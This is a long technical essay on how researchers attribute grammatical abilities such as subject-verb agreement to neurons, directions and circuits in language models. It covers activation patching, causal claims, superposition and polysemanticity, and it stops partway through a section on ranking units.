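# Attributing grammatical competence to parts of a language model: polysemantic neurons, distributed subspaces and entangled circuits

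## What a causal claim about grammar in a language model says

A language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Such models now write whole pages with hardly a grammatical mistake, and since about 2018 linguists and computer scientists have tried to find the parts of the network responsible. They report their results in sentences like "these neurons make the model's verbs agree with their subjects". A sentence like that is a causal claim, because it implies that changing that part of the network would change the model's grammatical ability.

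Causal claims about grammar in a language model belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a network's behaviour by its internal computations. They are hard to state correctly, partly because one short sentence can contain half a dozen assertions that each need their own test.

### Minimal pairs

The standard example is English subject-verb agreement, the rule that a verb matches its subject in number. Linguists study it with minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, usually so that only one is grammatical. An example is "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and "The keys to the cabinet is on the table". This pair is hard because the noun next to the verb, "cabinet", is singular, so a system that matched each verb to the nearest noun would choose "is". Linguists call such a misleading noun an attractor.

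To run the test, a researcher gives the model "The keys to the cabinet" and checks whether it assigns a higher probability to "are" than to "is" as the next word. If it does, it passes. In 2016 Linzen and colleagues tried this on an older kind of network, which did much worse than chance when four attractors came between the subject and the verb. Three years later, as *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) recounts, Goldberg found that BERT, an early transformer, was nearly perfect on the same task. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles on syntax in transformers and reports median accuracies above 85% for every kind of agreement on BLiMP, a collection of 67,000 English minimal pairs.

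Probability and grammaticality are still different things. GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons. The example comes from Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, who use it to explain why researchers need pairs at all. In their account, the probability of a sentence s is a sum over the messages m that it might express, and over whether the writer expressed the message correctly (g = 1) or with an error (g = 0):

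P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m)

The last factor, how likely anyone is to want to express m, can outweigh the others. Both sentences in a good minimal pair convey the same message, so this factor is the same for both and the remaining difference reflects grammar. Some critics object that people can judge a sentence on its own, and that a model with a real grasp of grammar should allow a single cut-off in probability between good and bad sentences. Hu and colleagues predict that no such cut-off need exist, because messages differ so much in probability. Their tests on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese support the prediction.

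So the measure is sound for comparisons within a pair, but it only describes the output. Two networks could both produce "are" through quite different computations.

### The parts that a claim can name

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector, that is, a list of numbers, for each word position, and passes it up through a stack of layers. This running vector is the residual stream. Every layer takes it as input and adds something to it, and two kinds of component do the adding:

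- An attention head computes a weight for each position up to the current one and adds a weighted mix of information from them. A head can in this way bring the plural number of "keys" forward to the position just before the verb.
- An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It computes a list of intermediate values, the MLP neurons, and turns them into an addition to the residual stream.

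After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next word. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers, and its residual stream has 768 numbers at each position. GPT-3 has 9,216 heads.

Some researchers use "neuron" to mean a value inside an MLP, while others mean one coordinate of the residual stream or of a layer's output vector. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, use a more general term, mediator, for whatever unit a researcher places between input and output in the causal chain. A mediator can be the output of a whole layer, a head, a single neuron, a group of neurons, or a direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons. Neurons and heads are already parts of the model, but researchers have to find a direction that does not line up with any neuron, using a trained classifier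 or some other added tool.

Three facts about networks complicate every choice of unit. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. The July 2026 survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* gives the example of a neuron that fires for both plural nouns and comments in Python code. A distributed subspace is a set of directions, each spread over many neurons, that together encode a property such as grammatical number. Entangled circuits are groups of connected components that produce different behaviours but share some components or compensate for one another, so researchers cannot alter one circuit alone.

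### Ablation and activation patching

The simplest way to find out what a component does is to remove it, which is called ablation. The researcher runs the model on "The keys to the cabinet", replaces the component's activation (the number or numbers it outputs) with zero, and then runs the later layers as usual. If the advantage of "are" over "is" shrinks, the component contributed to it. Zero has no special meaning inside a network, so many researchers prefer to use the component's mean activation over a large set of texts.

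Ablation is blunt, though. A component may carry the information that the text is English, that it is about furniture and that the subject is plural, and ablation removes all of this at once. Activation patching is more selective, because it replaces the activation with the one the component has on a different, carefully chosen input. The procedure that Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe goes like this for agreement:

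1. Choose two prompts that differ only in the property of interest, such as "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet".
2. Run the model on the singular prompt and save its activations.
3. Run the model on the plural prompt, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one.
4. Compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" with those of the ordinary run on the plural prompt.
5. Repeat for every component of interest.

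Patching cannot find the components that process what the two prompts share, so the choice of prompts determines what the experiment tests. A researcher who changes "cabinet" to "cabinets" and leaves "keys" alone will find the components that carry the number of the attractor rather than the number of the subject.

Patching can also run in two directions. Heimersheim and Nanda call the prompt that shows the behaviour "clean" and the other "corrupted". Noising puts corrupted activations into the clean run to find which ones break the behaviour. Denoising puts clean activations into the corrupted run to find which ones restore it.

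### The indirect effect

Researchers express the result of a patch as an indirect effect. Let x be the prompt, z the component, z′ the value that the component takes on the other prompt, and m some measure of the output. Then:

IE = m(x, with z set to z′) − m(x)

(Mueller and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, which only flips the sign.) The total effect is the change in m when the researcher swaps the prompt itself.

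Here is a small example with invented numbers. The researcher patches a single MLP neuron.

| Run | p(are) | p(is) | p(are) − p(is) | p(is) / p(are) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The keys to the cabinet" | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| The same prompt, with the neuron at its value for "The key to the cabinet" | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| "The key to the cabinet" | 0.03 | 0.24 | −0.21 | 8.00 |

If m is the difference between the two probabilities, the indirect effect of the neuron is 0.08 − 0.15 = −0.07. The total effect is −0.21 − 0.15 = −0.36, so the neuron accounts for about 19% of it.

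*Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021) instead measures the relative change in the ratio of the wrong verb form's probability to the right one's. With the invented numbers, the neuron's indirect effect is 0.50 / 0.25 − 1 = 1 and the total effect is 8 / 0.25 − 1 = 31, so the same neuron now accounts for about 3% of the total effect. Both figures are correct, but a statement that a neuron "explains" some share of agreement means little until the reader knows the measure.

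Real experiments average over many prompts. Finlayson and colleagues sampled 300 prompts for each sentence structure. They found average total effects between 1,000 and 5,000 in GPT-2 models of various sizes when the verb directly followed its subject. The effects were near zero in models with random weights, so the sensitivity to grammatical number comes from training.

### Six claims that look alike

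"This component handles agreement" can mean any of the following.

| Claim | What it asserts | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The component's activations carry the number of the subject | Train a classifier to predict the number from the activations, and check it on new sentences |
| Effect | A change to the component changes the odds of "are" against "is" | Patch it and measure the indirect effect |
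| Necessity | The preference for "are" disappears without it | Ablate it, or noise it with values from the singular prompt |
| Sufficiency | It is enough to bring the preference back | Denoise it: put its value from the plural prompt into a run on the singular one |
| Specificity | It serves agreement and not other abilities | Compare it with matched control components, and measure other abilities too |
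| Generality | It plays the same role for other inputs | Repeat the interventions on new words and new sentence structures |

*Presence* is the weakest of these. Researchers call the classifier a probe. A powerful probe may learn the task itself from accidental cues, so careful researchers also train it on random labels and check that it does much worse. Even if the probe passes this check, the later layers may not use the information it found. In 2021 Elazar and colleagues deleted information such as parts of speech from BERT's activations and found that easily decodable information did not always matter much to the model's predictions.

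Claiming an *effect* requires an intervention, but interventions support weaker conclusions than people tend to draw from them. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort evidence using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, which has three rungs, from lowest to highest: correlations, average results of interventions, and statements about what would have happened on one particular input. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. A successful patch shows that intervening at a particular place changes verb number under the tested conditions. It does not show that this is *the* agreement mechanism, or even a mechanism the model normally uses. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) stresses that a patch can produce the expected output through components that are dormant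 in the ordinary run.

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a component is *necessary* if the behaviour disappears when it is removed, and *sufficient* if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy case to show why tests of these properties can mislead. Suppose that component C fires if either A or B does. Noising A alone then has no effect, because B still activates C, and the same goes for noising B alone. A researcher who tests one component at a time will conclude that neither matters. If C instead needs both A and B, denoising either one alone restores nothing, so a test of sufficiency misses both.

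Real models contain backup components. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which other components made up for about 70% of what an ablated one had contributed. Finding no effect from a single ablation is therefore poor evidence that a component is unused.

Sufficiency has the opposite weakness, because it can be too easy to show. A late component receives the results of all the earlier ones, so denoising it also restores their contributions. In the extreme case, copying the entire residual stream at the last layer and final position restores "are" perfectly but teaches the researcher nothing, since the model computes the next word from that vector alone. Joshi and colleagues are stricter than Heimersheim and Nanda about necessity too. They place the claim that a given sentence would have come out differently without the component on the top rung, and hold that it requires an explicit model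 of what stays fixed. They regard testing in both directions as a practical step towards that.

A test of *specificity* depends on the choice of comparison. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a paper about models' explanations of themselves, points out that a few components will often score highly on any readout because they matter for fluent text in general. The remedy is to compare the candidate components with controls that match them in layer, kind and general importance, since random components are too weak a comparison. For agreement, intervening on the candidates should disrupt verb number more than intervening on the controls does, while leaving pronouns and past tenses, for example, largely intact.

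Showing *generality* requires tests on new examples, because a patching result is evidence only about the kind of prompt that produced it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes evidence as strong when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement for the circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to held-out examples.

Published work often falls short of this. Graichen and colleagues found interventional methods in only 19% of the studies they reviewed. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that readers could take roughly half of them to assert more than the evidence supports, often because of verbs like "encodes". In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) checked ten papers for a section stating the assumptions behind their causal claims and found none. Five of the ten offered a validation score as causal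 support without stating those assumptions. The sample is too small and hand-picked to give much evidence of how common this omission is, but it includes some of the best-known papers in the field.

### From a mechanism to knowledge of a rule

If all six claims have been established for some set of components, does the model know the rule of agreement? The question goes back to Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence and performance. Linguistic competence is a speaker's knowledge of the language's rules. Performance is how the speaker uses that knowledge on a particular occasion, when memory limits, distraction and slips of the tongue can interfere. A single success or failure therefore does not settle whether a capacity is present, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

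Lakretz and colleagues found that a large version of GPT-2 fell below chance on agreement in nested sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are", and concluded that transformers lack a core part of human competence. But in the group's earlier experiment, the human subjects had received instructions, examples and feedback, while the network received none. When Lampinen put a few example sentences before each item, a larger model, Chinchilla, did better than the humans even on the hardest items.

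Researchers disagree about where in a model to look for competence, and whether it can be separated from performance. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) equates competence with the probabilities a model assigns to sentences, and performance with its answers to questions. The linguist Roni Katzir rejects the distinction for these systems, arguing that their behaviour directly reflects their competence, so a failure is a failure of competence. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) equates competence with what researchers can recover from internal representations. Models scored higher on that measure than on explicit tasks. This definition seems too generous, since recovering information from a model shows only that the information is present.

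Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023), in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, offer a more demanding definition. They first write down which properties ought to determine the answer. For the verb in "orangutans, a genus of apes, are primates", the number of the subject ought to matter and the inserted phrase ought not to. They then intervene on the model's representation of each property and check whether the output changes when it should and only then. Competence C is the average similarity S between the outputs of the model M and those of the correct causal description G under the same interventions:

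C = average over inputs x and settings z of S( M(x | do(z)), G(x | do(z)) )

In causal notation, "do" marks a value that the researcher has imposed. Davies and colleagues used a score that builds in a form of specificity, because a model loses points for relying on irrelevant properties. They applied it to word meanings in BERT and a related model, and used verb agreement only as an illustration.

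Even a good score depends on the test sentences. A mechanism that copies the number of the first noun onto the verb would give the right answer on every prompt of the form "The keys to the cabinet", and its components would pass the tests for necessity and sufficiency. But given "Near the keys, the cabinet", it would produce "are". The researcher would have found a real mechanism, but not one that implements the English rule, under which the verb agrees with its subject.

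Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, are among those who think that the internal evidence already supports real linguistic structure. They argue that probes and interventions reveal hierarchical representations abstract enough to hold across languages, though they grant that models sometimes parse sentences wrongly and do not always generalise as people do. Some of the best evidence for this view comes from a 2018 experiment by Giulianelli and colleagues. When a network had chosen the wrong verb, they shifted its activations towards the subject's correct number, and its accuracy rose. The network had apparently misrepresented the number and then used the mistaken value, which is hard to explain if the representation plays no part in choosing the verb.

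The philosopher Gabe Dupre argues that if human competence differs greatly from human performance, as Chomsky's school holds, then a network that learns from performance will probably reveal little about that competence. His objection applies to conclusions about people and leaves open whether the model has a competence of its own. Salhan and Voudouris, in *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, criticize the method. They say its results are hard to reproduce and often unfalsifiable, because researchers may use almost any function to match activations with grammatical variables, and with enough freedom they will find some match. They would allow only matches that fit the rules linguists have described, and would then test for necessity and sufficiency.

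The July 2026 survey takes a position in between. It concludes from the evidence that models use reusable mechanisms for some grammatical behaviours, which rules out pure memorisation of word sequences, but that these mechanisms are distributed, vary between models and depend on word frequency, so they are not a human-like symbolic grammar. The survey distinguishes locating a circuit from confirming that it implements a general rule. For agreement, it calls for evidence that the circuit is causally necessary, that it generalises beyond templates, and that word frequency does not provide a simpler explanation. Much of the survey's own material comes from templated prompts, and it concedes that the field cannot yet definitively distinguish a linguistic circuit from a pathway that merely compensates for another one. The middle position is therefore a reasonable summary of many studies, but it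 does not support claims about any particular set of neurons.

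## Why neurons and grammatical properties do not match one to one

All six claims would be easier to test if a language model stored the subject's grammatical number in a single neuron. Researchers could find that neuron, switch it off and check whether the model got verb agreement wrong. But they often find that a single neuron responds to unrelated things. In ResNet50, an image classifier, Dreyer and colleagues found one neuron that fires for lipstick and wild boars, and another that fires for hedge mazes and toy terriers. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) cites these as typical. Neuroscientists have found similar cells in the brain and call this property mixed selectivity, according to *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022).

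### The superposition hypothesis

The best-known explanation of polysemantic neurons comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, although *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) traces the idea back to earlier work on word embeddings. It starts from the assumption that a network represents each feature, such as "this noun is plural", as a direction in activation space. If feature i has the value fᵢ and the direction wᵢ, the activation vector is

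h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

A later layer can read a feature back with a linear readout, which takes the dot product of h with the feature's direction. The dot product multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results.

Readouts do not disturb one another if all the directions are at right angles. But a space with 768 dimensions can hold only 768 such directions, and text has far more properties that help to predict the next word. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks exceed this limit by using directions that overlap slightly. The number of directions that can be almost at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that linear readouts can recover exponentially many features stored like this, as long as only a few are active at once. However, the overlap causes interference,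 because an active feature also changes the readouts of features whose directions overlap with its own.

Interference causes little error when features are sparse, that is, absent from most inputs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works through the smallest case. Two features share one neuron, and each is independently present with probability p. The first pushes the neuron to +1 and the second to −1. A ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, recovers the first feature from the neuron's value and the second from that value with its sign flipped. This fails only when both features are present and cancel out, so the expected squared error is 2p². Keeping one feature and dropping the other would give an expected error of p. For p = 0.05, the error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 without it, and sharing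 is better whenever p is below one half.

A purely linear readout does much worse in this case, never explaining more than half of the variance of either feature, however rare the features are. A low score from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a feature is absent.

Elhage and colleagues tested whether training really produces such arrangements. They trained small networks to compress a list of artificial features x into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it:

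x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here the columns of W are the feature directions and b is a constant offset. The researchers varied how sparse the features were and how heavily errors on each one counted. With five features, two dimensions and no sparsity, the network kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

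The same network without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions. Its loss is roughly a sum of two terms, where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i:

L ~ Σ Iᵢ(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ(wⱼ · wᵢ)², with the second sum over all pairs i ≠ j

The first term shrinks as the network represents more features, and the second measures interference between them. In the linear network, representing an extra feature always increases the second term by at least as much as it reduces the first. The ReLU changes this balance because, when only one feature is active, it removes negative interference without adding error.

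Grammatical number does not obviously have to share a dimension with other features. In the toy networks, the less important features lost their own dimensions first, and all features shared dimensions only when sparsity was high. Plural nouns are common, and their number matters for predicting verbs. The theory therefore allows number to have its own dimension, but that dimension need not correspond to a single neuron.

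### Three features in two dimensions

An invented model has two neurons and three features: plural, past tense and program code. The features' directions have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart. Some of the toy networks also learned this arrangement.

| Feature | Direction | Its readout without neuron 1 | Direction after a 45° rotation | Its readout without neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural | (1, 0) | 0 | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.50 |
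| Past tense | (−0.50, 0.87) | 0.75 | (−0.97, 0.26) | 0.07 |
| Program code | (−0.50, −0.87) | 0.75 | (0.26, −0.97) | 0.93 |

In the intact model, a feature that is present alone has a readout of 1. If only "plural" is present, h is (1, 0) and the other two readouts are −0.5, which is the interference. If "plural" and "past tense" are both present, h is (0.5, 0.87) and both readouts fall to 0.5. If all three features are present, they cancel out and h is (0, 0), the same as when none are present.

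If a researcher sets neuron 1 to zero, the vector for "plural" becomes (0, 0) and its readout falls from 1 to 0. This makes neuron 1 look like a plural neuron, but zeroing it also changes the vector for "past tense" from (−0.5, 0.87) to (0, 0.87), which cuts that readout from 1 to 0.75. The readout for "program code" falls by the same amount. In general, removing a neuron lowers each feature's readout by the square of the feature direction's coordinate on that neuron.

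If we rotate all three directions and their readouts by 45 degrees, the angles between the features stay the same, so every readout of the intact model is unchanged. But removing neuron 1 now only halves the plural readout, while it nearly eliminates the past-tense readout. A researcher running the same experiment would therefore report a past-tense neuron. Since the two models behave identically when intact, the original "plural neuron" resulted from how the features were aligned with the neuron axes.

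### When the axes mean something

Whether such a rotation is possible depends on what the network does with the vector next. Inside an MLP, the network applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU to each neuron separately, so the computation depends on the neurons' axes. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1), so the rotation changes the result. Elhage and colleagues call such axes privileged.

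The residual stream has no activation function of its own. Apart from a normalisation step, the layers read from it and write to it through weight matrices. Rotating the whole stream and adjusting the matrices to match would give a model with the same outputs but different coordinates. The stream's axes are therefore arbitrary, at least in theory, and Elhage and colleagues usually reserve "neuron" for privileged axes.

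A privileged axis makes features more likely to line up with neurons but does not guarantee it. In another experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 ReLU neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. Every neuron served a single feature when each feature was present in at least 30% of inputs, and many features when each was present in 0.1%. At frequencies in between, many neurons had a large weight for one main feature and smaller weights for some others. A researcher who labels such a neuron by the inputs that activate it most strongly will see only the main feature.

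Some coordinates of the residual stream stand out in practice, although in theory none should. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tentatively attributed this to Adam, a common training algorithm that scales its updates separately for each coordinate. Later experiments support this explanation. A post titled *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* reports that the effect disappeared in a small language model trained with plain stochastic gradient descent. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports that a version of Adam that does part of its calculation in rotated coordinates effectively eliminated the extreme values.

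These special coordinates are probably by-products of the training procedure rather than places where the model stores particular concepts. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) gives some support for this from a task unrelated to language. Rotating the axes changed the solution that Adam found by about a third of its size but did not change the one that gradient descent found. The original axes did not give systematically better results than the rotated ones.

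McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine copies of Pythia-70M, a small open model, each trained from a different random start. Their residual streams differed by what looked like random rotations. A dictionary of feature directions learned from one copy described another copy's activations worse than guessing their average. After a single fitted rotation, the dictionary worked almost as well as it did on its own copy. Coordinate 300 in one copy therefore has no particular relation to coordinate 300 in another.

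What a claim about a neuron refers to therefore depends on where the neuron is. The claim that an MLP neuron serves agreement may be false, but it is about a unit that the model processes separately. The same claim about a coordinate of the residual stream is about one direction out of infinitely many. Ablating that coordinate may well have a real effect, but the researcher should check that ablating random directions does not have as large an effect.

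### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A neuron can be polysemantic even in a model with enough dimensions for all its features, so "polysemantic" and "in superposition" are not synonyms, though people often use them interchangeably. Suppose that two features lie at right angles in two dimensions, each on its own neuron. After a 45-degree rotation, both neurons respond to both features, but the features still do not interfere with each other. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) defines features as being in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder can still recover each of them to a chosen accuracy, a definition that Shi and colleagues adopt. The rotated features are not in superposition because their directions do not overlap. This matters in practice because another rotation can give each of the two features its own neuron again, whereas no rotation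 can give five features in two dimensions an axis each.

Polysemantic neurons can also arise by chance. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues show that random starting weights sometimes cause several features to share one neuron, and training can then strengthen the overlap even when there are enough neurons for every feature. They call this incidental polysemanticity.

Some neurons may also appear polysemantic because words themselves have several senses. A neuron that fires for "bank" as a lender and "bank" as a riverside may simply be detecting the word. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured the overlap in active MLP neurons between pairs of sentences. In all nine models they tested, the same word in two senses produced more overlap than two words with the same sense. But when they corrected for this in GPT-2, only 6.5% to 10.4% of the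 neurons that a standard score had flagged as polysemantic lost that label. The correction was deliberately cautious, so the true share may be larger, but words with several senses do not seem to account for most polysemantic neurons.

Grammatical number can cause the same confusion. In English, a final "s" marks the plural on nouns ("keys") and the singular on verbs ("opens"). A neuron that only detected this letter would respond to both plural nouns and singular verbs, so it would seem to mix unrelated grammatical properties.

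Some evidence for polysemanticity is also weaker than it looks. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that over 60% of GPT-2's most active neurons were the same for both classes of IMDB, a two-class dataset. The study counted the top 30% of neurons, so two random sets would share about 30% of their members, and neurons that are active on nearly all text would increase the overlap. Neuron labels can also mislead. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), cited by Shi and colleagues, found coherent patterns about as often in the inputs that most strongly activated random directions as in those that most strongly activated real neurons.

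Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in real language models comes from superposition and how much from competing explanations, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* still calls superposition a hypothesis for these models. Liu and colleagues (2025) found indirect support for it. In a toy model with strong superposition, the error is inversely proportional to the network's width, and they found a similar relation in open language models, with a fitted exponent of 0.91 where the theory predicts 1. But they examined interference only in the final step, where the model converts its activations into word probabilities, so the match provides little evidence about the layers that would process agreement.

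Researchers have also disputed whether networks learn to compute with shared neurons or only to store features in them, and Shi and colleagues recount the exchange. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply ReLU to 100 features, and took its low error as a sign that it computed more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) traced this advantage to an unintended mixture of the features in the task, and it vanished when they removed the mixture. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained a network on the clean task. With the usual squared error, it handled half of the features and dropped the rest. When they raised the errors to the fourth power instead, the features shared neurons, with each feature using 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons and each neuron serving 10 to 12 features. Networks can evidently learn to compute with shared neurons,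 but whether they do depends on the training objective, and results from toy networks do not show how common such sharing is in language models.

### Features that are not single directions

Some features take more than one direction to represent. Mueller and colleagues point to models that represent the days of the week as a circle, which takes two dimensions. Removing one dimension would flatten the circle, making days on opposite sides hard to distinguish. Shi and colleagues also describe quantities that vary along curved surfaces. It is unclear how common such features are.

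Solinsky and Pakhomov found that Pythia-70M treats the two grammatical numbers of English asymmetrically. Removing features for "plural" from the subject made the model produce singular verbs, but the corresponding features for "singular" had much less influence. This differs from what the toy networks would suggest, since features that never occurred together tended to lie in opposite directions there, like two ends of a single line. Solinsky and Pakhomov also found features on plural nouns that had no effect on the verb. They conclude that the model marks the plural and treats the singular as the default, and two larger models gave similar results. If they are right, a researcher who looks for a "singular neuron" may find nothing, even though the model handles singular subjects well.

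### How ablation goes wrong

Shared neurons can lead researchers to claim wrongly that a neuron is specific to one property. Suppose a researcher ablates neuron 1 in the unrotated example and tests the model on prompts like "The keys to the cabinet". The plural readout collapses, but the damage to "program code" goes unnoticed because none of the prompts contains code. The toy networks suggest that this problem is systematic, because features in them were more likely to interfere if they seldom occurred together. If the same is true of language models, the features that share a neuron with "plural" will often be missing from a set of agreement prompts.

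Even a test of the right ability can miss damage from ablation if it only counts correct answers. Suppose the model chooses "walked" over "walk" whenever the past-tense readout is above 0.5. Ablating a neuron lowers that readout from 1 to 0.75, so every answer stays correct, and the researcher reports that the neuron affects agreement but not tense. Measuring the change in probabilities would reveal the loss.

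The opposite error is to miss a cause because it is spread across many coordinates. If the direction for "plural" has equal weight on all 768 coordinates of a vector, removing any one of them lowers the readout by 1/768, or about 0.13%, which will rarely change a verb. A researcher who ablates the coordinates one at a time will find nothing, although together they carry the whole signal. Removing a random half of them does not help either, because it halves the plural readout but also removes about half of every other feature that is spread in the same way.

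Selecting the coordinates with the largest effects can make a distributed direction look like a small group of specialised neurons. In a random direction in 768 dimensions, the weights are uneven by chance, and the largest tenth of them, 77 coordinates, carry about 44% of the readout. Removing those 77 would reduce the readout of an unrelated random direction by only about 10%, so they appear specialised even though nothing in the model sets them apart as a group. Before claiming to have found a group of specialised neurons, a researcher should therefore run the same selection on random directions and show that the real group carries a larger share of the readout.

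## Claims about individual neurons

Researchers usually look for grammar neurons in the same way. They choose sentences that contrast in the property of interest and rank the model's neurons by their behaviour on those sentences. Then they ablate the top-ranked neurons and test the model on new sentences. Finally, they compare the damage with the damage from ablating random neurons, and check whether the ablation also impairs other abilities. Small choices at each step can greatly change the result.

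### Number units in an LSTM

Some of the best evidence for agreement neurons comes from an older kind of network. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied an LSTM, which processes a sentence one word at a time and stores information in memory cells. Their network had two layers of 650 units. They generated sentences from templates, 600 for every combination of singular and plural nouns, and set each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn. Each time, they counted how often the network still preferred the correct verb form. Two units stood out:

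| Sentence | Accuracy, intact (%) | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the boys greet" | 100 | loss under 10 points | loss under 10 points |
| "the boys near the car greet" | 92.0 | 48.0 | loss under 10 points |
| "the boys near the cars greet" | 99.0 | 78.3 | loss under 10 points |
| "the boy near the cars greets" | 87.2 | loss under 10 points | 54.2 |

Without unit 776, the network's accuracy fell to chance when a singular noun came between a plural subject and its verb. Unit 988 played the same role for singular subjects. No other unit consistently had such a large effect.

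Lakretz and colleagues could also explain how these units work. At every word, an LSTM updates each memory cell C:

new C = f · (old C) + i · (candidate value)

The forget gate f and the input gate i are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at each step. To keep the number of "boy" while it processes "near the cars", a unit needs f close to 1 and i close to 0. In a separate search for units that track sentence structure, the researchers found unit 1150, whose activity stays high from the subject to the verb and then drops. Its connections to units 776 and 988 push f up and i down, as the explanation requires. This agreement between the connections and the ablations supports the claim much more strongly than the ablations alone would. The gates also act on each unit separately, which supports the claim further because it makes the units' axes privileged.

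It would still be wrong to call these two units the network's agreement neurons, because other units also carried the number. Removing either of the two therefore made little difference when the verb directly followed the subject. The team identified ten of these other units, which tracked the most recent noun and so were useful only over short distances. Ablating all ten lowered accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than ablating random sets of ten did, across 1,000 such sets.

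The results also depended on the choice of test sentences. On a collection of natural sentences, removing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing unit 988 had no comparable effect. A researcher who used only that collection would have missed unit 988, the singular unit.

### Indirect effects in transformers

Finlayson and colleagues studied transformers two years later. They measured each neuron's indirect effect when the subject changes number, rather than zeroing neurons. Their "neurons" are coordinates of vectors as wide as the residual stream, not the more numerous neurons inside an MLP.

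The results depended on whether anything separated the subject from the verb. In "The athlete confuses", the effects of the strongest 5% of neurons in each layer kept growing towards the top of GPT-2. With even one adverb in between, as in "The kids gently admire", the effects peaked at the bottom and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero. Transformer-XL, a related model, showed the same two patterns. XLNet, whose training presents words in many orders, showed only the second pattern. Finlayson and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 and Transformer-XL have two agreement mechanisms, one of which works only when the subject and verb are adjacent.

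The layer patterns are rather weak evidence for two separate mechanisms. When the verb directly follows the subject, GPT-2 predicts it from the subject's position, so information about the subject's grammatical number can stay there up to the last layer. If another word comes between them, attention heads have to move that information to a later position before the last layer. A single mechanism with an extra step could produce both patterns. This might also explain XLNet's pattern, because XLNet predicts each word from that word's position, so the information always has to move.

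The team also tested whether different sentence structures use the same neurons. In GPT-2 Medium, similar structures shared more of their strongest neurons, roughly matching a hand-made table of grammatical similarity. But the researchers presented layer 21 of 24 because it fitted the table best, so a typical layer would match less well. In larger models, the strongest effects were smaller and more spread out across layers, which suggests that claims about single neurons become harder to support as models grow.

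### Choosing the sentences and ranking the units

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, applied the routine far more broadly, testing seven open models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters on all 67 grammatical phenomena in BLiMP, which has 1,000 minimal pairs for each. Their units are coordinates of the residual stream, counted separately after every layer. Gemma 3 4B, for example, has 87,040 units, because it has 34 layers with 2,560 coordinates each.

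For each phenomenon, they recorded the absolute value of every unit's activation at the last token of each sentence. They used a t-test to compare these values between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and selected the 1% of units with the highest scores, which is 870 units in Gemma.

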